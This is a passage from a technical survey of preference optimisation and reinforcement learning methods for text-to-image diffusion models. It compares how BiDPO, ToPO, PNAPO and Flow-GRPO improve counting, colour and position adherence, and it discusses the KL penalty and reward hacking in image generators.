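These gains look less striking beside supervised tuning, which reached an ImageReward score of 0.662 in the same tests. At $\mu = 0.9$, the loser's weight is often small, so the method nearly copies the winners, which works well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, where copying does harm, the method improved ImageReward only from 1.016 to 1.033 and left the aesthetic score about the same. On Ovis-U1, it brought GenEval back to 0.89, the score before tuning, and raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test with long,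 detailed prompts, from 83.8 to 84.8. The method mainly prevents Diffusion-DPO from damaging a model, and it can't add information about positions that the clicks never contained.

### Drift away from photographs

Even when adherence improves, the images as a set can become less like real photographs. Kim and colleagues tested four preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all trained on the pairs made from full and damaged prompts. They measured this effect with FID on 30,000 images generated from captions in the photo collection COCO.

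| Model | GenEval | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.425 | 13.05 |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 18.02 |
| With DSPO | 0.484 | 18.28 |
| With DSPO and step-by-step targets | 0.498 | 17.12 |
| With DDSPO, Kim and colleagues' own method | 0.505 | 16.39 |

DSPO, a related method, also trains on winners and losers. The step-by-step targets, which DDSPO also uses, replace the random noise in the loss with the reference model's predictions.

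FID rose with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the increase to a shift in prompts. The training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, many of whom wanted digital art. COCO's captions describe everyday photographs. A model tuned on images for DiffusionDB prompts may produce more artificial-looking images for COCO captions, which raises FID.

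The shift in prompts can't fully explain the rise in FID, because all four methods trained on the same prompts and FID rose by different amounts. It rose 5.0 points with Diffusion-DPO and 3.3 with DDSPO, so about a third of Diffusion-DPO's increase was avoidable with the same data. The experiment didn't use the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so these figures show how the training methods can affect FID, not how human taste affects it.

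Jiang and colleagues approached the drift in a different way, by keeping the base model in use during generation. At each step, their sampler starts from the base model's prediction and adds a multiple of the difference between the predictions of the tuned and the base model:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the tuned model in place of the prompt. A lightly tuned model is enough, because $w$ can amplify its effect. On SDXL, the average win rate over the base model was 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the published Diffusion-DPO model. Jiang and colleagues also report more varied images and a lower FID than with Diffusion-DPO. They compute FID against SDXL's own images, so it measures how far tuning has moved the model from its starting point and is not comparable with the figures above.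 Running both networks doubles image generation time.

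## BiDPO and related methods: preference pairs aimed at the prompt

Everyday choices between images rarely isolate one requirement of the prompt, so several teams have built pairs in which only one image meets the prompt and little else differs. Other teams have given more weight to the parts of ordinary pairs that relate to the prompt. Counting improved in nearly all of these experiments, and colour in most. Object positioning improved little or not at all, even when the training pairs included thousands of correctly arranged scenes.

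### Building the BiComp pairs

BiDPO is the most direct attempt to aim preference pairs at the prompt. In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) first built BiComp, a dataset in which the two images of a pair are meant to differ in one stated respect, such as the colour of one object. They took 49,725 captions from four existing collections and used FLUX.1-dev to generate two to four images for each.

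FLUX doesn't always follow the original caption, so a program wrote new captions to fit the images. A detector and a segmentation model outlined the objects, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B described each one, and a template combined the descriptions into a caption such as "a red ball and a blue cube". If the original caption asked for a red ball but FLUX drew a green one, the new caption would call it green. The number of objects in the new caption came from the detector's count.

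Qwen then generated a clearly different attribute, and the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit changed the picture to match. Images with exactly two objects got three more altered captions, one with the attributes swapped and two in which both objects share an attribute. These captions target attribute binding. For example, swapping the colors in "a red ball and a blue cube" gives "a blue ball and a red cube", which contains the same words but describes a different image.

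Moving objects proved too hard for the editor, so for positions, a language model wrote two layouts of the scene with different arrangements, and a layout-controlled generator drew an image from each. Finally, Qwen answered questions about every image, and the program discarded those whose answers contradicted the caption. Qwen had also described the images and proposed the changes, so errors that it regularly makes could pass this filter.

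The dataset has 57,474 original and 94,502 altered images. Of the altered images, 49 per cent concern colour, 18 per cent texture, 12 per cent numbers, 9 per cent shape, 8 per cent position and 4 per cent actions. Training used about 42,000 samples from BiComp and 12,000 from VisMin, an existing collection of pairs with small differences.

### Comparing captions as well as images

Diffusion-DPO compares two images under one caption. BiDPO instead compares two captions for one image, and does this for both images of a pair. Let $d(x,c)$ be the tuned model's denoising error on image $x$ with caption $c$, minus the frozen model's error. If $x_1$ fits caption $c_1$ and $x_2$ fits $c_2$, the loss for the pair is

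$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(-k\,[d(x_1,c_1)-d(x_1,c_2)]\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(-k\,[d(x_2,c_2)-d(x_2,c_1)]\bigr).$$

Each term keeps the image fixed, so a prettier picture gains no advantage. Together, the terms also compare the images. The sum of the two brackets can be regrouped as

$$[d(x_1,c_1)-d(x_2,c_1)] + [d(x_2,c_2)-d(x_1,c_2)],$$

which is a comparison of the two images under each caption. Every image and every caption is right in one combination and wrong in another.

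The last component is a map that gives full weight to errors inside the boxes around the altered objects and half weight to errors elsewhere. Liu and colleagues left the map out for numbers and positions, which depend on the whole scene. They trained small add-on matrices for SDXL over 200 steps, which took 13 hours on four H100 processors.

### Results by category

The table gives GenEval scores for SDXL after several kinds of training on the team's pairs.

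| Training | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Image comparisons only | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Caption comparisons only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| BiDPO without region weights | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
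| BiDPO with region weights | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

The full method's scores differ slightly in the paper's main results, at 0.59 for counting, 0.19 for position and 0.22 for attribute binding. The largest gains are in drawing both objects and in counting. Supervised tuning did not help, so the gains do not come simply from copying images made by FLUX, a stronger generator than SDXL.

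Training on image comparisons alone cut the counting score from 0.42 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the altered images were always the rejected ones and shared some trait, such as fewer objects, which the model learned to avoid regardless of the prompt. BiDPO would cancel such a bias, because each altered image is also the correct one for its own caption.

Training on caption comparisons alone, with only one image of each pair, ruined the model. The model can satisfy this loss by getting worse at denoising whenever it receives an altered caption, even though the altered captions are sensible prompts. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this collapse in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, although they also kept the image fixed and had a language model alter its caption, for example from "inside" to "outside".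 They first did supervised fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a large set of captioned images, and report better preference scores and prompt adherence than with the usual image pairs. The two experiments differ in model, data and starting point, so it's unclear which difference prevented the collapse.

The region weights added little. The counting score rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on GenEval but fell slightly on T2I-CompBench. The weights did not apply to pairs about numbers, so this difference may well be due to chance.

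The evidence on colour is less consistent than one would expect from a dataset this large. On T2I-CompBench, the colour score rose from 58.9 to 79.4, texture from 53.1 to 71.4 and shape from 46.9 to 60.5. On GenEval, attribute binding rose by only three or four points, which could be due to chance with 400 images. The gains on T2I-CompBench may be larger partly because 5,600 of the training captions came from that benchmark's own training prompts, which resemble its test prompts. The two benchmarks also score colours differently.

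The gains on GenEval 2 were similarly modest. The score for single requirements (the arithmetic mean) rose from 50.1 to 56.7, but the score for whole prompts (the geometric mean) rose only from 9.1 to 10.9.

Liu and colleagues report larger gains on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, for example from 8 to 27.6 per cent on prompts with six requirements. But the base and tuned models may have been scored in different ways. The base model's results are all multiples of 2 per cent, as they would be if someone had counted successes on 50 prompts, and the tuned model's are not.

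With pairs aimed at the prompt, the average HPSv2 score, the only measure of the pictures' appeal tested, rose from 30.2 to 32.9.

### ToPO: finding the difference in an ordinary pair

Xu and colleagues kept the human choices in Pick-a-Pic and changed how much each part of a pair counts. Their method, ToPO, estimates where, when and for which word the two images differ.

The frozen model receives both images with the same added noise, at four noise levels. At each patch $s$ of the latent, the program takes the gap between its errors on the winner and the loser:

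$$D(s) = \lvert e^w(s) - e^l(s)\rvert$$

Averaging this gap over the noise levels gives a weight for each patch, and averaging it over the patches gives a weight for each noise level. The winner's cross-attention maps then link the patches to words. If $A_k(s)$ is the attention that patch $s$ pays to word $k$, the word's weight is

$$w_k \propto \sum_s A_k(s)\,D(s).$$

The program projects these word weights back onto the image, so patches linked to words on which the images differ get more weight. If the prompt asks for a robot with the number 42 on its chest, and the number is legible only in the winning image, the chest patches should count for more than background patches that also differ. The gap measures only the size of the difference, so the human choice still determines which image the model should move towards.

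On SDXL, ToPO scored 0.617 on GenEval, compared with 0.592 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.578 for the base model. Counting rose from 0.419 in the base model to 0.492, and colours from 0.872 to 0.907. Position reached 0.168, or 67 correct images out of 400, compared with 51 for the base model, a difference that could be due to chance. On T2I-CompBench, ToPO and Diffusion-DPO had practically the same spatial score (0.225 and 0.226) and practically the same average over six categories.

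The 16 raters in the blind study also judged prompt faithfulness and visual appeal separately. They found ToPO's image more faithful to the prompt in 67.3 per cent of comparisons with the base model and more appealing in 73.3 per cent. Against Diffusion-DPO, the figures were 65.3 and 70.7 per cent. The automatic adherence scores differed much less, so the raters may sometimes have judged an image more faithful because they found it more appealing.

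Most of ToPO's lead over the published Diffusion-DPO model on Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from its starting checkpoint, which had already been tuned on the winning images. That checkpoint had an ImageReward score of 0.642, compared with 0.812 for ToPO and 0.250 for Diffusion-DPO, so it accounts for about 70 per cent of the lead. It also accounts for more than half of the lead on GenEval.

A control run with equal weights everywhere isolates the effect of the weighting better. It reached an ImageReward score of 0.769 and a GenEval score of 0.471, compared with 0.812 and 0.509 for the full method. The weighting therefore helped, but much less than the comparison with Diffusion-DPO suggests. Xu and colleagues also report a comparison in which Diffusion-DPO and the full method started from the same checkpoint. Diffusion-DPO again ended at an ImageReward score of 0.250, which is hard to reconcile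 with 0.769 for equal weights.

They also tested which words the weighting emphasises, using 60 controlled cases for each kind of requirement. Words for colour, texture and shape received 26 to 40 per cent more weight than other words. Words for numbers and positions received slightly less weight than other words, though the difference was not significant. This may be because "red" applies to a particular patch of the image, whereas "left of" describes a relation between two places and may not have a patch of its own.

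### CaPO and PNAPO: pairs labelled by reward models

Another way to obtain pairs is to let the model generate its own images and have reward models choose between them. In CaPO, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, generated $N$ images per prompt and converted each reward into an average chance of winning against the others:

$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\bigl(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\bigr)$$

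This puts different rewards on one scale. When several rewards were combined, the winners came from the images that no other image beat on every reward, and the losers came from the opposite end.

Before the rewards were combined, each was tested alone on SDXL. Tuning for a beauty score produced images that beat the base model's on that score 83.1 per cent of the time. Tuning for VQAScore, which measures adherence to the prompt, produced a win rate of only 53.2 per cent on VQAScore itself, and 50.6 per cent with the Diffusion-DPO loss, which is almost no improvement. So selecting pairs with an adherence score does not guarantee better adherence, even by that same score. Tuning for beauty with Diffusion-DPO also reduced adherence slightly, with a VQAScore win rate of 46.4 per cent.

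PNAPO, the method of Lu and colleagues that stores the starting noise, uses simpler pairs. The model generated two images for each of 20,000 DiffusionDB prompts, and the image with the higher score from the preference model HPSv2.1 was the winner. During training, PNAPO places each noisy image on the straight line between the picture and its stored noise. It also adapts $\beta$ to each pair, so that near-ties have little influence, and lowers $\beta$ late in training. On FLUX, the stored noise raised the HPSv2.1 score from 30.84 with Diffusion-DPO to 31.08, and the adaptive $\beta$ raised it to 31.71. Because HPSv2.1 was also used to label the pairs, GenEval is the more independent test. The table gives the GenEval results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

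| Model | Two objects | Counting | Colours | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| CaPO | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| PNAPO | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

PNAPO raised the counting score by 15 points and attribute binding by 10, although neither its prompts nor its labels specifically targeted them. The position score did not change. On FLUX, position rose from 0.20 to 0.24 and counting from 0.72 to 0.76, gains small enough to be due to chance. In a study, ten people chose the PNAPO version of FLUX in 72 per cent of comparisons for visual appeal and 52 per cent for matching the prompt.

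### Whether smaller differences teach more

BiComp's small edits are based on the idea that a comparison is more informative when the two images mostly match. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) argue for this in *Seeing Through Preferences*, drawing on research on human similarity judgments. People compare two things by first lining up what they share and then noticing differences between the matching parts. If the images show quite different scenes, there is little to line up, and the choice reveals less about any single feature.

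The PrefLens method starts with 7,459 human-labelled pairs and makes 100 damaged copies of each preferred image. Each copy combines 3 to 11 distortions, such as blur, warped shapes, noise, colour changes and erased regions. Two reward models score the copies, and PrefLens keeps a varied selection of those that differ clearly enough from the original, which it uses as the rejected images.

Three annotators ranked images from base SDXL, from Diffusion-DPO trained on the original pairs, and from Diffusion-DPO trained with PrefLens. They ranked the PrefLens images first for 60 to 69 per cent of prompts, depending on the prompt set. This is evidence that training on pairs of images with small differences can improve general quality.

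The tests of composition are weaker evidence. On 500 prompts, a vision-language judge ranked the PrefLens version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 first for prompt adherence in 43.8 per cent of cases, compared with 29.8 per cent for the base model. Bansal and colleagues also report higher TIFA scores. But a blurred copy of an image of two cups still shows two cups in the same places, so most of these pairs contain no information about number or position. The gains may come from clearer objects, which are easier for a judge to recognise.

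Preference tuning can also fail when the paired images differ too little, because a useful pair needs a visible difference in the feature the model should learn. When Bansal and colleagues made the rejected images with AugMix, a standard set of mild image alterations, SDXL's average win rate over its base version was 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for PrefLens. Many of the AugMix copies looked almost the same as the originals, so the labels were close to arbitrary.

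*What to Show and How to Show* describes failure-guided preference supervision (F-GPS), which aims preference pairs at a model's known failures. Small programs recreate the model's recurring errors in an image while preserving the rest of its content. The paper tests the method on written text and reports better prompt adherence. Text suits the method well because the correct letters are known and a program can easily produce wrong ones. *TextAlign* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a vision-language model scores generated text by answering yes-or-no questions about specific defects, and the combined answers guide the tuning. Text improved while several general preference scores stayed competitive, and people also favoured the tuned models' text.

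### Why position lags behind

Counting improved most clearly, by 17 points with BiDPO and 15 with PNAPO. Colour scores also rose by two to four points on GenEval's single-object prompts, where they were already high.

One explanation for the weak results on position is that stored pairs rarely contain a correct example of what the model can't yet draw. This is plausible for SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic, where, by the earlier estimate, both images would be wrong in about three quarters of pairs about position. It fits Stable Diffusion 3 Medium less well. At a success rate of 0.32 on position, exactly one of two images would be right in 44 per cent of pairs, compared with 49 per cent for counting. The model would therefore have almost as many useful pairs for position as for counting, yet its counting score rose sharply and its position score stayed the same.

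That calculation assumes prompts like GenEval's. DiffusionDB users probably specify positions much less often, so few pairs would be relevant. Even when one image had the right arrangement, HPSv2.1, which builds on CLIP, might have scored the other higher.

BiComp provides a better test because its 7,919 altered position images come with matching originals, and each image has its own caption, so the training data included correct examples. Tuning still raised SDXL's position score only from 0.11 to 0.19 on GenEval, and its spatial score on T2I-CompBench from 21.2 to 23.4. Some of the GenEval gain came from fewer missing objects. If SDXL had drawn both objects as often as the tuned model did, but arranged them no better than before, it would have scored about 0.14. The tuned model's 0.19 is no better than random arrangement, which would score roughly 0.22 at the same rate of drawing both objects.

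A lack of correct examples is therefore at most part of the explanation. The position pairs made up only 8 per cent of BiComp, and they were less precise than the others. The generator drew each layout as a new image, so the two scenes could differ in many details besides the arrangement. SDXL's CLIP text encoders and the weak training signal in the early denoising steps may also have limited the gain. Liu and colleagues did not train on position pairs alone, which would have helped to show whether the pairs were too few or hard to learn from. Online reinforcement learning with a reward that checks positions achieves far larger gains, so the limit isn't inherent in preference tuning.

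## Flow-GRPO: reinforcement learning with rewards that check the prompt

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval position score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.99, a far larger gain than any method based on stored pairs achieved. The model generates a group of images for each prompt, a program checks them against the prompt, and training makes the steps that produced the better images more likely. Most of the gain carries over to new objects, but much less carries over to prompts with many requirements. Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO damages image quality or makes all the images look alike.

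### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn a high reward. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues treat each denoising step as one action. Given the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the current latent $z_t$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next latent:

$$\pi_\theta(z_{t-\Delta} \mid z_t, c),$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the step. The model receives a reward only once, for the finished image.

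This approach goes back to DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train earlier diffusion models with reinforcement learning. Flow-GRPO extends the approach to flow-matching models and compares images using a method taken from GRPO, which researchers had already used to improve reasoning in language models.

### Adding randomness

A flow-matching model normally follows its predicted velocity, so each latent leads to exactly one next latent. Reinforcement learning then has no alternative steps to try and no step probabilities to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh random numbers $\xi$ at every step:

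$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta\, v_\theta - \Delta\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\xi, \qquad \hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

The term $\Delta\,v_\theta$ is the ordinary step along the velocity. The sampler also removes slightly more of the network's estimate of the noise in the latent, $\hat\epsilon$, than usual, to offset the fresh noise it adds. With small enough steps, the two changes balance, and the latents at each noise level have the same distribution as under the ordinary sampler. Each step is now drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so the program can calculate how probable the chosen step was.

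The amount of fresh noise is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. In the text-rendering experiment, training was slow with $a = 0.1$ and much faster with 0.7, while 1.0 brought no further benefit. Even higher values ruined the images, so the reward dropped to zero and training failed.

Generating images takes most of the compute in training. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step images have blurred details and colour drift, but training only depends on which images in a group are better. The trained model still generates images with 40 steps.

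### Four giraffes

For counting prompts, the reward depends on how far the detected number $N_{\text{gen}}$ is from the requested number $N_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\lvert N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}\rvert}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group. The advantage of image $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2},$$

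where $G$ is the number of images and $\bar r$ is their average reward. Suppose the model draws four images for "a photo of four giraffes", and the detector finds 4, 3, 2 and 4 animals.

| Giraffes found | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −1.51 |
| 4 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

The average reward is 0.8125 and $s$ is about 0.207. Training makes the steps that produced the two correct images more likely and the steps that produced the other two less likely. The image with three giraffes has a fairly high reward, but its advantage is negative because that reward is below the group average. If the other images had all shown two giraffes, its advantage would have been positive.

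PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. But if every image in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if every image is wrong. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) saves compute by predicting from a prompt's text how much the model would learn from it, before generating any images. Trained this way on GenEval, Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed only about 44 per cent as many iterations to reach the final score it got with random prompt selection.

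Dividing by $s$ also magnifies the penalty for rare mistakes. Liu and colleagues use groups of 24 images. If 23 are correct and one has the wrong number of objects, that image gets an advantage of −4.8, whether the count is off by one or two.

### Limits on each update

The program generates a group of images with the current model, then adjusts the weights to make good steps more probable. For each step, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one:

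$$\rho_t^i = \frac{\pi_\theta(z^i_{t-\Delta}\mid z^i_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z^i_{t-\Delta}\mid z^i_t,c)}$$

Training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t}\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of denoising steps and the clip function cuts off the ratio at $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, making a good step more than 1.2 times as probable as before earns nothing extra. The same applies to making a bad step less than 0.8 times as probable. This keeps a single batch of images from changing the model too much.

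While clipping limits each update, the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both models' steps are Gaussian with the same spread, so the penalty reduces to a squared difference between their velocities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2}\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Clipping may not work as intended in Flow-GRPO. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the later GRPO-Guard paper identified a failure of clipping and corrected it by normalising the ratios.

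### Three experiments

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately with each of three rewards, two of them checkable and the third from the reward model PickScore. Each time, they trained small add-on matrices on 512 by 512 pixel images, using 24 A800 GPUs.

The first experiment used GenEval's checks. Images for counting prompts were scored by the giraffe rule. For colours and positions, an image earned part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position was also right. The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, excluding any that matched a test prompt, even with the objects in a different order. Position made up about 41 per cent of the training prompts, counting 29 per cent and attribute binding 18 per cent. The table gives the results of this experiment and of a separate run in which the model was trained on 60 kinds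 of object and tested on 20 others.

| Category | Base | Flow-GRPO | New objects: base | New objects: Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

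The true overall gain is probably smaller than 32 points, because the same detector and rules produced both the reward and the final score. GenEval's score for the base model is probably also too low. Kamath and colleagues found that human scores for two closely related models, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 3.5 Large, were five to seven points higher than GenEval's. Benchmark drift also weakens the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an autoregressive image generator that scored 0.84, below the tuned model.

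The second experiment rewarded correct spelling. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts for signs with a given text. The reward was the text-accuracy measure described earlier, which is 1 minus the number of letter edits per requested character, with a minimum of 0. Average text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The prompts were all for signs, so the result doesn't establish how well the model would handle a full poster.

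Training with PickScore as the reward raised the average PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. On DrawBench, the aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.92 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28.

*V-GRPO* (2026) lists scores for all three Flow-GRPO models on each other's tasks. It also lists their ImageReward scores, which are useful because none of the models was trained on ImageReward.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
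|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GenEval checks | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
| Text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1.29 |

Training on either checkable reward slightly improved the skill that reward didn't test. Training on PickScore produced the highest ImageReward but lowered the GenEval score by nine points, even though PickScore takes the prompt as input. More effective optimisation therefore doesn't make up for a reward that hardly responds to counts and positions.

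### Why position improved this time

The base model drew both objects in 78 per cent of GenEval's two-object images. If it had placed them at random in one of four directions, its position score would have been about 0.20, close to its actual 0.24. So it apparently made little use of words such as "left of" and "above". Flow-GRPO raised the score to 0.99, which is far too high to be chance, so training must have taught the model to follow such words.

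A model that arranges objects almost at random is a good starting point for reinforcement learning, because it is right some of the time on every prompt. At a success rate of 0.24, only about one in 700 groups of 24 images would contain no correct arrangement. The check rewards the correct images, and the model gradually learns to link the arrangement to the wording.

BiDPO's stored pairs also included correct arrangements, but its model improved little on position. Flow-GRPO's results are hard to compare with BiDPO's because it used a share of position prompts five times larger and a different base model. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, testing several training methods with the same group size and the same rewards. One method trained the model to copy the best image in each group, and another applied a version of Diffusion-DPO to the best and worst images. Flow-GRPO did better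 than both on the GenEval and PickScore tasks. Diffusion-DPO came second when the updated model generated new images every 40 steps, but did worse when all the images came from the original model. This suggests that training on new images helps, and using the whole group seems to help further.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

On new objects, the model's position score is 0.84, which is 0.15 lower than on familiar objects but more than three times the base model's. This shows that the model did more than memorise where particular objects belong.

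Counting generalised less well. In another test, the model trained on prompts for two, three or four objects and was then tested on prompts for five or six. Its success rate rose from 13 to 48 per cent, so some of what it learned applies to larger numbers. But it still failed on more than half of the images, compared with 5 per cent on ordinary GenEval counting prompts.

T2I-CompBench++ uses other objects and relations. Liu and colleagues found the following changes there after training on GenEval prompts.

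| Kind of requirement | Base | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Numbers | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Other relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

Scores for the 2D position of objects, which the reward checked, improved by far the most. Scores for texture, which it didn't check, fell slightly, and those for relations such as "wear" or "talk to" barely changed.

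Gains were much smaller on GenEval 2, whose prompts combine three to ten requirements. *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models* (Khan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 18.1 out of 100 for the base model and 23.4 for the version tuned on GenEval. The base model reached 21.95 when CLIPScore picked the best of eight images. The training prompts included none of GenEval 2's verbs, materials or patterns, and no number above four. The model can get any one of these wrong even if it has learned to place two objects correctly. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

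*MeanFlowAdvantage* (Tang, Xie and Lin, 2026) reports a larger gain from another reinforcement learning method, DiffusionNFT, which raised the base model's GenEval 2 score from 0.104 to 0.224. But the base model seems to have generated its images without classifier-free guidance. Its ImageReward score of −0.46 is close to the −0.58 that *V-GRPO* lists for unguided images, and far from the 0.85 for guided ones. DiffusionNFT's final GenEval 2 score is close to Flow-GRPO's, so the low starting point probably explains most of the apparent difference in gain.

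The evidence is less direct for free-form prompts. On DrawBench, the model tuned on GenEval scored higher than the base model on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, two preference models whose scores combine prompt adherence with visual appeal. In the *SPROUT* experiment, better prompt selection sped up progress on the long, detailed prompts of DPG-Bench about as much as on GenEval. This suggests that training on short templates also helps the model follow longer descriptions, at least in an old model with much room for improvement.

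Bhatnagar's human evaluation of a similar model gives a lower estimate than GenEval. On new prompts, a single image from the tuned model was correct only slightly more often than the best of 16 images from the base model.

### Training without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues repeated all three experiments without the KL penalty and measured image quality on DrawBench. Their measures included DeQA, a model that gives lower scores to images with distortions, damaged textures and similar low-level defects.

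| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checks | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checks | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
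| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

With the GenEval reward, the models trained with and without the penalty both scored 0.95 on the task, but DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it. A badly blurred image with four recognisable giraffes earns the full reward, so only the penalty in the training objective protects image quality, by penalising departures from the base model's predictions.

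Liu and colleagues found that a model with a suitable KL penalty preserved quality and eventually reached the same reward as one without it, though it took longer to train. The penalty therefore differs from stopping training early, which also keeps a model close to its starting point but ends training before the model reaches that reward.

With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores stayed high without the penalty, but variety collapsed. The images converged on a single style, and different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. None of the scores in the table measure this loss of variety, because each image is scored separately.

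The formula for ideal tuning explains the collapse. It multiplies the probability of an image by $e^{r/\beta}$, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, almost all the probability goes to the images with the highest reward. With GenEval's checks, every correct image gets the same highest reward, but PickScore rarely gives two images the same score, so a style that scores even slightly higher can replace the others.

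*DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to rewards that score each image separately from the others in its group. It describes near-identical faces and viewpoints, and argues that ordinary regularisation overlooks the early denoising steps, which do most to preserve variety. A KL penalty may therefore slow the loss of variety without preventing it. A uniform style can also be a problem in released models.

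### How much reward hacking remained

Liu and colleagues conclude that very little reward hacking occurred in the runs with the KL penalty, and the broad quality scores support this conclusion. After tuning on GenEval, DeQA fell by only 0.06 and the aesthetic score by 0.14, while ImageReward rose. Khan and colleagues independently found a similar pattern on GenEval 2 prompts, where the aesthetic score fell from 5.51 to 5.41 and the preference score HPSv3 rose from 6.66 to 7.13.

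Liu and colleagues mention occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. Khan and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO can produce less realistic images, including some with floating objects. A floating object can still pass a position check, and an average quality score may hardly change. Rewards of this kind also don't detect artifacts such as deformed bodies, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports images with many artifacts under a wide range of rewards.

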